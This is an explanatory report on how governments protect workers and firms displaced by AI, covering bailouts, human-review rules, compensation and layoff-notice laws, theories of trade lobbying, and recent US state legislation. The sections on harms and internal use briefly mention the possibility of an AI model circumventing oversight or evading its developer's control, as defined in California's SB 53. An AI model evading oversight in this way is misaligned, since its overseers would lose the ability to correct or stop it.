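# Political Protection of Workers and Firms Displaced by AI, and Its Effects on Safety

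## What does it mean to protect an incumbent from AI?

Protection from artificial intelligence (AI) is state action that spares people or firms some of the loss when AI takes their work or customers. Governments protected earlier losers by lending to failing companies, taxing foreign steel and paying redundant factory workers to retrain. AI threatens a different group, including many office workers, because it can now read documents, answer customers and make routine decisions. Legislatures in the United States have begun to respond, and their responses also affect safety. A law that keeps AI out of a task prevents any harm the AI would have done there, so protecting livelihoods may also make AI less dangerous, or it may move the danger elsewhere.

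Economists call a firm already established in a market an incumbent. The term can also describe an occupation or a group of workers, such as a town's taxi drivers when driverless cars arrive. Displacement is the loss of an incumbent's work or customers to AI. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes two ways this happens. An employer may adopt AI and need fewer staff, or a new company that has relied on AI from the start, with a small payroll, may take the older firm's customers. The difference matters politically because staff whose employer adopts AI want help against a decision of their own management, while owners and staff who both lose out to a newcomer can lobby together.

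Protection is any government action that spares an incumbent some or all of its losses from AI, by supporting it, hindering its rival or compensating it. The definition depends on an action's effect, not its motive. For example, several American states forbid health insurers to deny treatment based solely on a computer's decision. Legislators passed these laws to benefit patients, but the laws count as protection because they also reserve some work for people.

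### Four kinds of protection

A state can protect an incumbent with a bailout, which is public money or guarantees that keep a failing firm or industry operating. For example, it might guarantee a bank loan to a translation agency that has lost half its clients to AI. Banks can produce much the same result less visibly by lending to zombie firms, which cannot cover their debt costs from their earnings and survive on favourable credit or state support. Zombie lending means renewing loans to such firms, or making the loans cheaper, so that the lender need not record a loss. It becomes a form of protection when regulators encourage or tolerate it.

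A state can also protect an incumbent by hindering its rival instead of supporting the incumbent financially. It can ban an AI service, reserve a task for licence holders, or pass a human-in-the-loop rule, which requires a person to make, approve or supervise a decision that AI could make. In Washington State, for example, only physicians and other licensed health professionals have been allowed to refuse advance approval of a treatment on medical grounds since 11 June 2026, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports. Licensing regimes in medicine, law and finance predate AI, and Tawil counts them among the things that slow its spread because they restrict which tasks it can legally perform.

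Compensation lets AI take over the work and pays the workers it displaces. Wage insurance, for instance, gives cash to workers who find a new job at lower pay. If a clerk's salary fell from $50,000 to $38,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay her $6,000 a year. The American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme of retraining and income support for workers who lost jobs to imports.

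The fourth kind, a duty to give notice of displacement, costs the state almost nothing. The federal WARN Act requires employers of 100 or more people to announce plant closings and mass layoffs 60 days ahead, as MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* explains. California has its own version, and from July 2027 employers there that lay off workers because of AI must also list the job functions the AI will take over.

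Advance notice belongs with the other forms of protection because it gives workers time and is often what remains of a stronger proposal, though one could fairly object that it is not protection at all, since it does not directly spare anyone a loss. For example, the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that California's bill at first required 90 days' warning before AI displaced 25 or more workers, or a quarter of the workforce if that was fewer. Larger employers would have had to give affected staff a right of first bid on other positions, and no employer could have discharged them during the notice period without a substantiated reason. Later drafts dropped those clauses and, after that, a duty to report when a company stopped hiring because of AI. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 changes what a layoff notice contains but leaves the coverage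 thresholds, the 60-day period and the penalties as they were, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a summary by the law firm Littler.

### Training, internal use and deployment

A rule can apply to one stage of an AI model's development and use without applying to the others. In training, a developer runs very large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until it performs well. Internal use is the developer's use of its own systems, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations. Deployment means putting a system to use for customers or the public.

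California's law on the largest AI developers treats these stages separately. The term "frontier developer" usually means a company that trains the most capable AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, defines it as a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the statute, deploying such a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. The developer must publish a report on the model before or at deployment. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, normally every three months, so the law also covers models that have not been released to customers. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier developers,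 which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

When an insurer buys access to a model and runs it in a back office, that counts as deployment rather than internal use in this sense. The developer has deployed the model to the insurer, and the insurer has deployed it on its policyholders. Nearly every measure that protects an incumbent acts at the deployment stage, because that is where the incumbent encounters AI.

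### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

The harms at issue also come apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, treats malicious use separately from malfunctions, and divides malfunctions into failures of reliability and loss of control. That yields three dangers:

- An accident is harm from a service in ordinary use that gets something wrong, such as a medical chatbot with bad advice.
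- Misuse is deliberate: a person employs AI for fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system.

According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the same assessment also lists labour market effects under a third heading, systemic risks. The experts therefore count displacement as an AI risk in its own right. It differs from the other three in that its victims know who they are and can vote on it.

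The size of the harm varies as much as its cause. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A wrongly refused insurance claim falls far below that threshold, and a rule about insurance claims does not address weapons.

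Accidents happen mostly after deployment, because a service has to be used to hurt anyone. Misuse also depends largely on deployment, though a thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they guard against such theft. Loss of control can begin before deployment, with a model that a company uses only for its own research. SB 53 therefore also requires large developers to assess the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use.

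### One insurance office under all four

A hypothetical insurer employs 200 people to settle car and home claims. A software company offers it a system, built on a frontier developer's model, that reads each claim, examines the photographs and decides what to pay. Management estimates that 20 people could supervise it. Meanwhile, a new company with a tiny staff has started selling similar policies for less.

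Insurers were among the companies that tied job cuts to AI in November 2026, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reported that Allianz Partners, the travel and assistance insurance arm of the German group Allianz, announced in July that it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions across Europe, out of more than 22,000, and gave AI as a reason.

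Suppose first that the state keeps the old insurer in business with a guarantee that persuades its bank to renew a loan the insurer cannot service. The 200 workers may keep their jobs for a while. The newcomer goes on using AI at full speed, so the guarantee does not affect any stage of AI work. Policyholders face fewer accidents only if they stay with the old firm and it keeps using people instead of AI. But an ordinary loan guarantee does not stop the rescued insurer from spending the money on the claims system and dismissing the staff anyway.

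A human-in-the-loop rule changes more. Florida's legislature considered one for insurance claims in 2026. Under that proposal, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), AI could have assisted with a claim and even recommended a refusal. But before the insurer could refuse a claim or reduce a payment, a qualified person would have had to analyse the claim independently of the AI, check the AI's output for accuracy, and make the decision. The insurer would have had to record that person's name and reasons. This is a demanding version of the rule because the person repeats the work instead of only approving it. Georgia's law for health insurers, which takes effect in January 2027, requires only that a licensed provider review and approve a refusal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

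A committee amendment to the Florida rule required human review only for refusals, partial refusals and reduced payments, so the system could approve claims by itself. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a month and refuses or reduces 2,000. If every claim took equal time, 40 of the 200 clerks could do the required reviews. Contested claims take longer, so the office would need rather more. The rule would therefore save perhaps 20 or 30 of the 180 jobs at risk. In health insurance, such a rule might save no clerks' jobs, because the laws in Washington and Georgia reserve the decision for clinicians. The insurer would lose part of its savings, but its cheaper rival would have to hire reviewers too.

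The rule applies at deployment, and its safety purpose is to prevent one kind of accident, the wrongful refusal of a claim. It does little about misuse, because the system may still approve claims alone, including a fraudulent one supported by AI-generated photographs of a dented car. It does not directly address loss of control, because the developer trains its next model and uses it internally whatever the claims office does. Its only effect there is indirect, since a developer that sells less to insurers has a little less to spend on training.

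Even the narrow effect can be weakened by leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or sectors where the restriction does not apply. The Florida bill exempted reinsurance and title insurance, among other lines, so an insurer could have automated those first. While the rule holds, the models also improve but the office's use of them does not, which creates an overhang, a gap between what existing AI could do and what people use it for. If a later legislature repeals the rule, the office may close that gap in a few months, with little experience of how the system fails. The bill cleared its first House committee by 18 votes to 0 but died in the Senate's Rules Committee on 13 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's page on *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

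Compensation would leave the claims system alone. The 180 would leave with income support, a training course or wage insurance, and the software would go into use on Monday. Allianz Partners is a private-sector parallel. It spent six months in talks with its works councils, the bodies that represent employees inside European firms, and expects to make the job cuts through severance agreements, early retirement and similar arrangements. Compensation does not directly affect any stage of AI work or any of the three dangers. It may still affect safety through politics, if workers who expect support have less reason to demand a ban.

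Requiring notice affects the office least. Management must tell the staff in writing 60 days ahead that AI will take over claims assessment, or pay up to $500 for each day it fails to, but the system goes live either way. If employers fill in the form honestly, the public gains a record of where firms are deploying AI, which a safety regulator could also use. New York's experience is discouraging. Giella found that no notice cited AI in the year after the state began asking whether layoffs were related to it.

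How much this protection matters beyond the workplace depends on two things. The first is which states, if any, will protect incumbents from AI on a large scale, since governments have rescued some losing industries and not others. The second is whether protection slows the risky activity or only moves it to an exempt line of insurance, to a state without the rule, or back into the developer's own laboratories, where there were never claims assessors' jobs to protect.

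## Why do governments protect losing industries, and when do they let them fail?

Governments shield some of the people who lose to a cheaper rival and leave others to cope. American steelmakers and farmers have enjoyed special protection for decades. The Luddites, skilled English weavers who lost their work to machines in the early nineteenth century, failed to stop them. Economists have explained the difference mostly by studying foreign trade. AI resembles a cheaper import in the relevant way, because many customers gain a little each and the people who used to do the work lose a great deal.

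### Concentrated losses and diffuse gains

If an AI system at the insurer described earlier, with 200 claims staff, eliminates 180 jobs that pay $50,000 each, the clerks lose $9 million a year. If it also saves a million policyholders $15 each, they gain $15 million in total. The public comes out ahead, but the clerks may well win a political fight over the system. Somebody about to lose $50,000 will attend a hearing, donate to a campaign and vote on the issue, while almost nobody will do that for $15. A policyholder can also leave the campaigning to others, because she would get the lower price whether or not she helped. Economists call this free riding, and it weakens large groups with small stakes far more than small groups with large ones.

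American dockworkers are a recent example. In the essay *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht recounts how automated ports seemed within reach for about two months, until the longshoremen's union blocked them. Cheaper shipping would have benefited people far beyond the docks, but nobody fought for it as hard as the union fought for its members' jobs.

Concentrated losses don't fully explain protection, because almost every new technology has concentrated losers and most of them fail to stop it. A fuller explanation would also cover how much influence a lobby can buy and what resistance it faces.

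### What a lobby can buy

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, a paper whose final version appeared in 1994, supplied one for tariffs. In their model each industry has owners of something useful only there, such as a steel mill. In some industries the owners form a lobby, which offers politicians contributions that depend on the tariff they set. Politicians want the money, but they also care about the welfare of voters in general. The tariff that results is:

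t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

- t is the tariff as a fraction of the world price, so 0.05 means 5%.
- I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not.
- α (alpha) is the share of the population that some lobby represents.
- a is the weight politicians give to a dollar of public welfare, compared with a dollar of contributions.
- z is the industry's domestic output divided by imports of the same good.
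- e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%.

The formula comes from weighing the transfer to producers against the waste the tariff causes. Suppose a tariff increase raises the domestic price by a dollar. Domestic producers gain a dollar on every unit they make. Buyers pay a dollar more on every unit, but on imported units the dollar goes to the treasury, which in the model returns it to everyone equally. The public therefore transfers a dollar to producers for each domestic unit, and lobby members, who make up a fraction α of the public, pay that fraction of the transfer. This gives the I − α in the numerator. The waste arises because some buyers give up imports they valued at more than the world price. Politicians count this waste as harm to the public, with weight a, and again as harm to lobby members, with weight α. They stop raising the tariff when the weighted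 waste from another dollar on the price equals the lobbies' net gain.

For example, suppose an industry has a lobby (I = 1) in a country where lobbies represent half the population (α = 0.5) and politicians value welfare 50 times as much as contributions (a = 50). If the industry produces five times as much as the country imports (z = 5), and e is 1, the right-hand side is (0.5 / 50.5) × 5, or about 0.05, and the tariff is about 5%. If imports grow until they match domestic output, z falls to 1 and the tariff to about 1%. With z = 5, an industry without a lobby would have a tariff of about minus 5%, which in effect subsidizes its foreign rivals and leaves it worse off than under free trade.

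Protection also disappears in the model if every industry has a lobby and everyone belongs to one, because each group then loses as much from other industries' protection as it gains from its own.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999) tested the formula on 107 American manufacturing industries. Because countries negotiate tariffs with one another, they looked instead at other barriers, such as quotas and anti-dumping duties. They measured the share of each industry's imports that faced such a barrier in 1983, which averaged 13%. They counted an industry as having a lobby if its campaign contributions passed a threshold. By this test, chemicals and machinery had lobbies, while toys and musical instruments did not. Among industries without a lobby, protection rose with import competition, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that protection falls with import competition among industries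 with a lobby. The estimate was in that direction but was too imprecise to confirm the prediction.

Contributions seemed to have surprisingly little influence. Welfare carried about 98% of the weight in the government's decisions and contributions about 2%, although the data ruled out zero weight on contributions. An earlier version, Goldberg and Maggi (1997), estimated the ratio of the two weights at 50 to 88, and the example above uses the bottom of that range. Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of α was also high, at 84% to 88%, with a wide margin of error. Replacing 0.5 and 50 with their main estimates lowers the 5% tariff in the example to below 1%.

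There are reasons to distrust such a low figure. By their measure, barriers covered only 7% of car imports, but Goldberg had estimated elsewhere that the limits on Japanese cars worked like a 60% tariff. Multiplying all their measures by up to three barely changed the results, but that would still raise the figure for cars to only 21%. Studies of Turkey and Australia also supported the model, though Krishna, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, later cautioned that the standard method of testing it may be "less of a test than previously thought".

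This work concerns trade and applies to AI only by analogy. In the formula, t can be read as the extra cost that a human-in-the-loop rule adds to an AI service, z as the amount of work people still do relative to AI, and e as how readily customers give up the AI service when its price rises. But a tariff raises revenue and a human-review requirement doesn't, so the same protection costs the public more. The rival in the model is also a foreign exporter with no lobby, whereas AI companies can make political contributions. Both differences suggest that incumbents will get less protection from AI than the formula implies.

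### Why shrinking industries lobby hardest

Historically, industries that lose ground to imports seem more likely to gain protection than to lose it, contrary to the formula. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) observe in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* that the most protected sectors in the United States and Europe, including agriculture, textiles, steel and shipbuilding, have all been in decline for decades. World trade rules tilt the same way. They let a country raise barriers when imports injure an established industry, but have no general exception for helping a growing one.

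Their explanation is that a declining industry can keep what it gains from lobbying. Suppose setting up a firm costs $10 million in equipment, training and advertising that nobody can resell. In a growing industry, an existing firm is worth about $10 million, because new firms keep entering until its value falls to that level. A subsidy that raises the value to $12 million attracts more new firms, and competition pushes it back to $10 million, so the firms that paid for the lobbying gain nothing. In a declining industry, a firm may be worth only $6 million. A subsidy that raises this to $9 million attracts no new firms, because entering still costs $10 million, and the existing firms keep the extra $3 million each.

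In this account, protection slows an industry's decline but does not reverse it. When Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud assume that demand falls permanently and that some firms close every year, firms keep leaving despite the subsidy, though the industry lasts longer than it would without one.

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud make a good case against the older explanation that governments dislike seeing any group's income fall sharply. The real wages of unskilled American workers fell substantially in the 1980s, and the government helped only a small subset of them, chiefly those in well-organised industries such as clothing. Their own theory can explain why a declining industry with a lobby spends more on lobbying than a growing industry with one. It can't explain why some losers never form a lobby, because it assumes that every industry already has a perfectly disciplined one and that setting it up costs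 nothing.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that where newcomers can easily enter a market, incumbents will seek rules that burden them rather than subsidies. Steel declined and nobody wanted to build new mills, but people will go on buying insurance, and newcomers with small payrolls can enter that market cheaply. If the state simply subsidised insurers, AI-based newcomers would collect the subsidy too. An old insurer would do better with a rule that burdens the way newcomers work, such as a requirement for human reviewers. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud warn that when protection comes with a barrier to entry, growing industries also have reason to lobby, and the public loses more. They mention medicine, where the profession controls entry through its standards, and suggest that trade unions could play a similar role.

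Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud note that the set-up cost could be a worker's investment in skills rather than machinery, which would explain why people whose training is useful only in a failing industry lobby to keep it going. A radiologist with more than a decade of training is in that position if AI learns to read scans.

### Voters who cannot tell whether they will gain

Voters can block a beneficial change without any lobbying. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that a majority can vote against a reform that would make a majority better off, even if every voter is rational and indifferent to risk.

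Their example, scaled up to 100 voters and put into dollars, has 60 voters in an industry that a reform will hurt and 40 in one that it will help. Each of the 40 will gain $2,000 a year. So will 20 of the other 60, who will move into better jobs, while the remaining 40 will each lose $2,000 a year. The country as a whole will gain $40,000 a year. If all the voters knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

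But nobody in the threatened industry knows who the 20 winners will be. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining $2,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing $2,000, an expected loss of about $667. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails 60 to 40.

Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that later proves unpopular, but people then learn how it affected them and can repeal it. A reform that would have proved popular can keep failing, because nobody finds out how they would have fared under it. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade before authoritarian governments imposed it, and became its strongest defenders afterwards.

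Ciccone's 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, found that uncertainty need not produce a bias against reform even in the original model. Because workers can always stay where they are, a reform offers them a chance of a large gain with a limited loss, which can make uncertainty attractive. Those who pay to retrain or move then have a stake in keeping the reform. Ciccone also points out that if all voters are equally ignorant of their own prospects, they will pass exactly those reforms whose gains exceed their losses.

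AI may come closer to Ciccone's last case than trade did, because fewer people can be sure it won't hurt them. Still, many office workers probably feel like the 60 in the example. They hear that the economy will gain and new jobs will appear, but nobody can tell a particular paralegal that she will get one.

A more important difference from trade is that a country needs a new law to cut a tariff, but AI spreads without one, except where the law already reserves a task for people. The difficulty of passing laws therefore helps doctors, because a legislature would have to act before AI could prescribe in their place, but it hurts translators, who would need a new law to protect them.

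### When the losers hold power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that a group strong enough to block a new technology will usually let it in and tax the proceeds, unless the technology also threatens the group's hold on power. People who lose only income either lack the power to resist, like the Luddites, or have enough power to take a share of the gains.

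In one model, a monopolist who also controls the government can pay to keep out a rival with better technology. Suppose he earns 10 from his own business, could instead collect 15 by taxing the rival, and gets another 40 from holding office. If he is sure to stay in office either way, he lets the rival in and ends up with 55 instead of 50. Now suppose the only change is that letting the rival in cuts his chance of staying in office to 60%. His expected income from doing so falls to 33 (60% of 55), so he would pay up to 17 to block the technology.

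Acemoglu and Robinson use this theory to interpret the spread of railways. By 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, compared with 1,357 in the Habsburg empire and 501 in Russia. Landowners stood to lose from industry in all four. In Britain and Germany they expected to keep their political influence and did not resist. In Russia and Austria-Hungary the rulers feared that factories and railways would bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reasons for this difference speculative, and although the four cases illustrate the theory, they are too few to be much of a test.

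The same logic applies to the dockworkers. Their power comes from being able to close a port by striking, and automation would take that away along with their jobs. An employer could promise them an income for life, but once the cranes were automated, the union would have little means of enforcing the promise. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument centres on this problem, that those who give way have no guarantee of being compensated afterwards. It suggests why a union might insist on a ban even if a buyout that the employer honoured would leave its members richer.

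*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) presents a fuller version of the theory, with a different prediction for whole countries. In this version, governments are unlikely to block progress where political competition is strong, because they can lose office for resisting it too. They are also unlikely to block it where rulers feel entirely safe. Rulers who face little competition but could still lose power are the most likely to do so. On that reasoning, democracies should seldom stop AI outright, although a well-placed group may still keep it out of particular tasks.

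### Who should win protection from AI

Together these theories suggest that occupations are more likely to win protection if they have a licence or a strong union and their members work in a particular place. The professional body that administers a licence can lobby, the licence keeps newcomers from competing away whatever the lobby wins, and the law already reserves the task for licence holders. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that the share of American workers who need a licence rose from 5% in 1960 to 25% in 2020. It says that licences often protect current providers and make it harder for displaced workers to enter growing occupations. So if the state shields nurses from AI with tighter licensing, a redundant claims clerk may find it harder to become a nurse, and she then has more reason to demand a ban on AI in her old job.

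Geographic concentration helps workers win protection because people who work near one another organise more easily and can swing a local election. Goldberg and Maggi found that it was among the main factors in whether an industry had a lobby, along with long job tenure and the kind of entry barriers that Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe. They did not single out unionisation, so the evidence that unions help comes more from episodes like the ports than from their data. Taxi drivers, who often hold a city licence and work in a single city, fit the pattern and have fought driverless cars. The health insurance laws in Washington State and Georgia also fit, since they protect clinicians but not clerks.

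Freelancers have almost none of these advantages. Anyone with the languages and a laptop can compete with a translator who finds her work online, so if the state subsidised human translation, new translators would soon share the benefit. Her clients can switch to AI at once, which in the formula means a high e and little protection. She has no colleagues in the same workplace to organise and no local representative who depends on translators' votes.

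Programmers are a harder case. They are numerous and well paid, and their training is expensive, so they ought to be willing to lobby. Goldberg and Maggi also found some sign that industries with many workers or high unemployment got more protection than the formula alone predicts, though the effect was not statistically significant. But most programmers need no licence, few belong to unions, and their employers are among the first to profit from replacing them. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Because Block's own managers decided on the cuts, managers and staff could not lobby together as a steel mill's owners and workers can.

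Employers might yet come to support limits on automation. In the economic model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm that automates also reduces its rivals' sales, because people without wages spend less. All the firms would be better off with less automation, but none will hold back alone, and a voluntary agreement would collapse. They therefore have a reason to want the state to limit them all. It is unclear whether many executives see themselves in that position, and Dorsey's prediction that most companies would soon reach his conclusion suggests that he did not.

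Leicht expects much stronger resistance than these theories imply. He notes that the white-collar workers whom AI threatens are richer, more numerous and more visible than the dockworkers, though much less localised. He and the lobbying models differ on whether a very large group of losers is strong because it has votes or weak because it cannot organise. The models tend to imply that it is weak, since the more people the lobbies represent, the less any of them can win at the others' expense. But the models give elections only a small role, and twenty million office workers could vote out a government without ever forming a lobby.

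### What stands in the way of protection

Workers and firms seeking protection from AI face opponents that the steel industry did not. A tariff on foreign steel mostly hurts foreign producers, who cannot vote, and buyers, who each lose a little. A ban on AI in accounting takes a market away from a few large domestic companies, so the losses are concentrated as well as the gains. The accountants' employers may also oppose the ban, since they would have kept the savings. AI companies will probably fight hardest against broad restrictions. A national limit on replacing office workers would cost a model developer a great deal, while a rule that one state's insurers must have a person sign refusals would cost it very little, so small, specific protections have the best chance of passing.

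Politicians most readily cite rivalry with China as a reason against protection, and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives this some support. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an outside threat makes rulers less inclined to block technology, because a ruler who falls behind may lose power to a foreign enemy. Russia's rulers turned towards industry only after defeat in the Crimean War showed how vulnerable backwardness had made them. But the dockworkers' case suggests that rivalry has a limited effect. Leicht points out that their union won even though America's rivals already had automated ports. Presidents may fear a weaker army more than a slower port. If so, fear of China should do more to shield the training of advanced models, which have military uses, than to open hospitals, courts and insurance offices to AI.

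Politicians also take account of the voters who gain, even though free riding keeps them from lobbying. Goldberg and Maggi estimate that politicians give these voters a great deal of weight. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied debates in 33 parliaments and found that governing parties sounded more interested in spreading AI than in restraining it.

Gains of this kind have more political force once people can see them. People rarely notice $15 off an insurance bill, but they do notice a free service that answers medical questions at midnight. If a legislature takes that service away, its users become losers with a specific grievance. Before the service exists, the only identifiable losers are the professionals it threatens. A legislature that wants to reserve a task for people will therefore find it much easier to act before the AI has customers than afterwards.

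## What have governments protected from AI so far?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the layoffs American employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all cuts rose faster, from about 5% to 21%, because employers announced fewer cuts overall. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total at 692,510, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier, largely because government, retail and warehousing cut far fewer jobs.

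Job cuts attributed to AI rose and fell over the year. AI accounted for 7% of announced cuts in January and nearly 40% in May, according to IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). Employers announced 38,579 AI cuts in May, more than a quarter of all AI cuts in the eleven months. AI cuts were low for three months in the autumn, then rose again in November at a different set of companies. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Giella that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month for all reasons, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008.

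The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so the AI cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count relies on the reasons employers give and doesn't independently measure what caused each cut. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that mass replacement of workers by AI was not showing up in the labour data. Executives may well prefer to blame AI for layoffs than to admit that sales are falling, which would inflate the count. It could also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that employers never fill and freelancers who lose clients. Nobody has a good estimate of either error.

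### What politicians propose

Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliaments gives the widest view of how politicians have responded. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and searched them for AI terms in many languages, which left 19,411 candidates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, picked out 5,317 that connected AI with work. Without being told the speaker's party, it recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done about it. The model and a human coder agreed about relevance on 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement fell to 85.8% on 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, which a second person coded.

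Chueri and Törnberg sorted the proposals into four groups:

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and support for adoption | 55.2% | infrastructure, help for firms that adopt AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | safeguards, moratoria, limits on surveillance |
| Training | 20.6% | reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | unemployment insurance, shorter working time, basic income |

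Compensation came up only about 125 times in more than three years. Most speakers who raised it wanted ordinary income support, and the rest mostly wanted shorter working hours. Research on automation had led political scientists to expect compensation to be at the centre of the debate. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have clearly lost out to AI so far for parties to compete over them.

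The 21.8% for restriction also includes many proposals that have little to do with layoffs. Chueri and Törnberg grouped the restriction speeches by topic, in what they describe as an exploratory exercise. The largest topic, at 36.1%, was copyright and the protection of the creative industries and media. Safeguards against displacement came second at 27.2%, or about 6% of all the proposals in the study. Copyright rules are also a form of protection, since they hinder AI companies that compete with writers and musicians. It makes sense that they lead the list, because publishers and musicians had organisations to defend their copyrights long before AI arrived, while claims clerks had no similar organisations.

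Parties disagree more about whether AI is bad for workers than about whether to discuss the subject. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view presented AI as a threat, and the radical left is the only party family that mainly favours restricting it. Greens see AI more often as a threat than as an opportunity, but they split evenly between restricting and promoting it. Social democrats mention threats and opportunities about equally but mostly favour adoption. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats present AI as an opportunity in at least four speeches out of five.

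The radical right also favors promoting AI over regulating its use in workplaces, which is more surprising, because several studies have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it. Chueri and Törnberg think this position fits better with the radical right's usual themes of national strength and falling behind other countries. If the radical right changed its position, the politics of protection could change quickly, because restrictions would then have support at both ends of the political spectrum.

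Cases outside the United States mostly follow the same pattern. The parliaments of Singapore and Taiwan discuss AI and work more than any others in the study, and Singapore has made AI adoption central to its economic and workforce strategy. In Germany, Green and Left members of parliament have pressed for workers' rights to information, explanation and human oversight when software makes decisions about them, but German speeches overall lean strongly towards presenting AI as an opportunity. In Britain, a Labour speaker acknowledged that AI would displace people and offered free AI training. In Canada, a New Democratic Party speaker made one of the rare calls for compensation, asking for employment insurance and income support for workers whom AI replaces. The study's 33 countries do not include China or South Korea.

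Political speeches are a weak guide to laws, as Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge, because laws also depend on coalition bargaining, courts, unions and employers. In the United States, the study covers only the House of Representatives, whose members are among the most optimistic about AI of all the politicians studied. It doesn't cover the American states, which have been passing restrictions.

### Notices that name AI

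The least demanding measures require employers to say when AI is behind a layoff. New York began asking this on layoff notices in 2025, and no notice cited AI in the first year. Challenger counted 19,756 job cuts announced in the state in November 2025 alone. Not all of those would have needed a notice, and most probably had nothing to do with AI. But it is hard to believe that AI played no part in any layoff that did need one, when employers across the country were publicly blaming AI for tens of thousands of cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the state has not made clear what counts as an AI layoff or whether employers must answer. Employers may also see little benefit in reporting AI layoffs on an official form, even when they are happy to tell investors about them.

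California's SB 951 is meant to be more exact. Its notice requirement applies when AI or other automation has caused a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site (*SB 951*, 2026). The employer must list the tasks the technology will take over, the type of technology, and the number, occupations and locations of the affected workers. The notice must state at the top that it concerns a technology displacement. The state's employment department will publish summaries every quarter. An employer could still deny that AI played a substantial part, since "substantial" is open to interpretation.

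The law also covers only workplaces with 75 or more employees, and it defines a mass layoff as 50 or more dismissals within 30 days. Suppose the insurer with 200 claims staff wants to dismiss 180. If it does so at once, it must file. If it dismisses them in four rounds of 45, five weeks apart, and keeps the office open, it would not have to give the state any of the details about AI, although other notice rules might still apply.

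Legislators dropped a duty to report hiring freezes from SB 951, which instead requires the employment department to report on AI's effects on hiring by January 2028. The report may include advice on whether to require notices of hiring freezes after all. A hiring freeze may matter more than a layoff to young people looking for a first office job, because they don't yet have an office job to lose.

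Connecticut has a similar rule. Governor Ned Lamont signed the state's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act in June 2026, and it took effect in October. The act requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, and it requires employers to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.

Congress has not passed anything comparable. In 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would have the Department of Labor collect and publish figures on the layoffs that companies and federal agencies make because of AI. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. Disclosure can attract sponsors from both parties because it doesn't commit them to further action. Hawley expects very high unemployment from AI, and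 Representative Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, says nobody yet knows when or how far AI will change the workforce, but both can want better figures. A national report would also improve on the Challenger count if employers told the government more than they have told New York.

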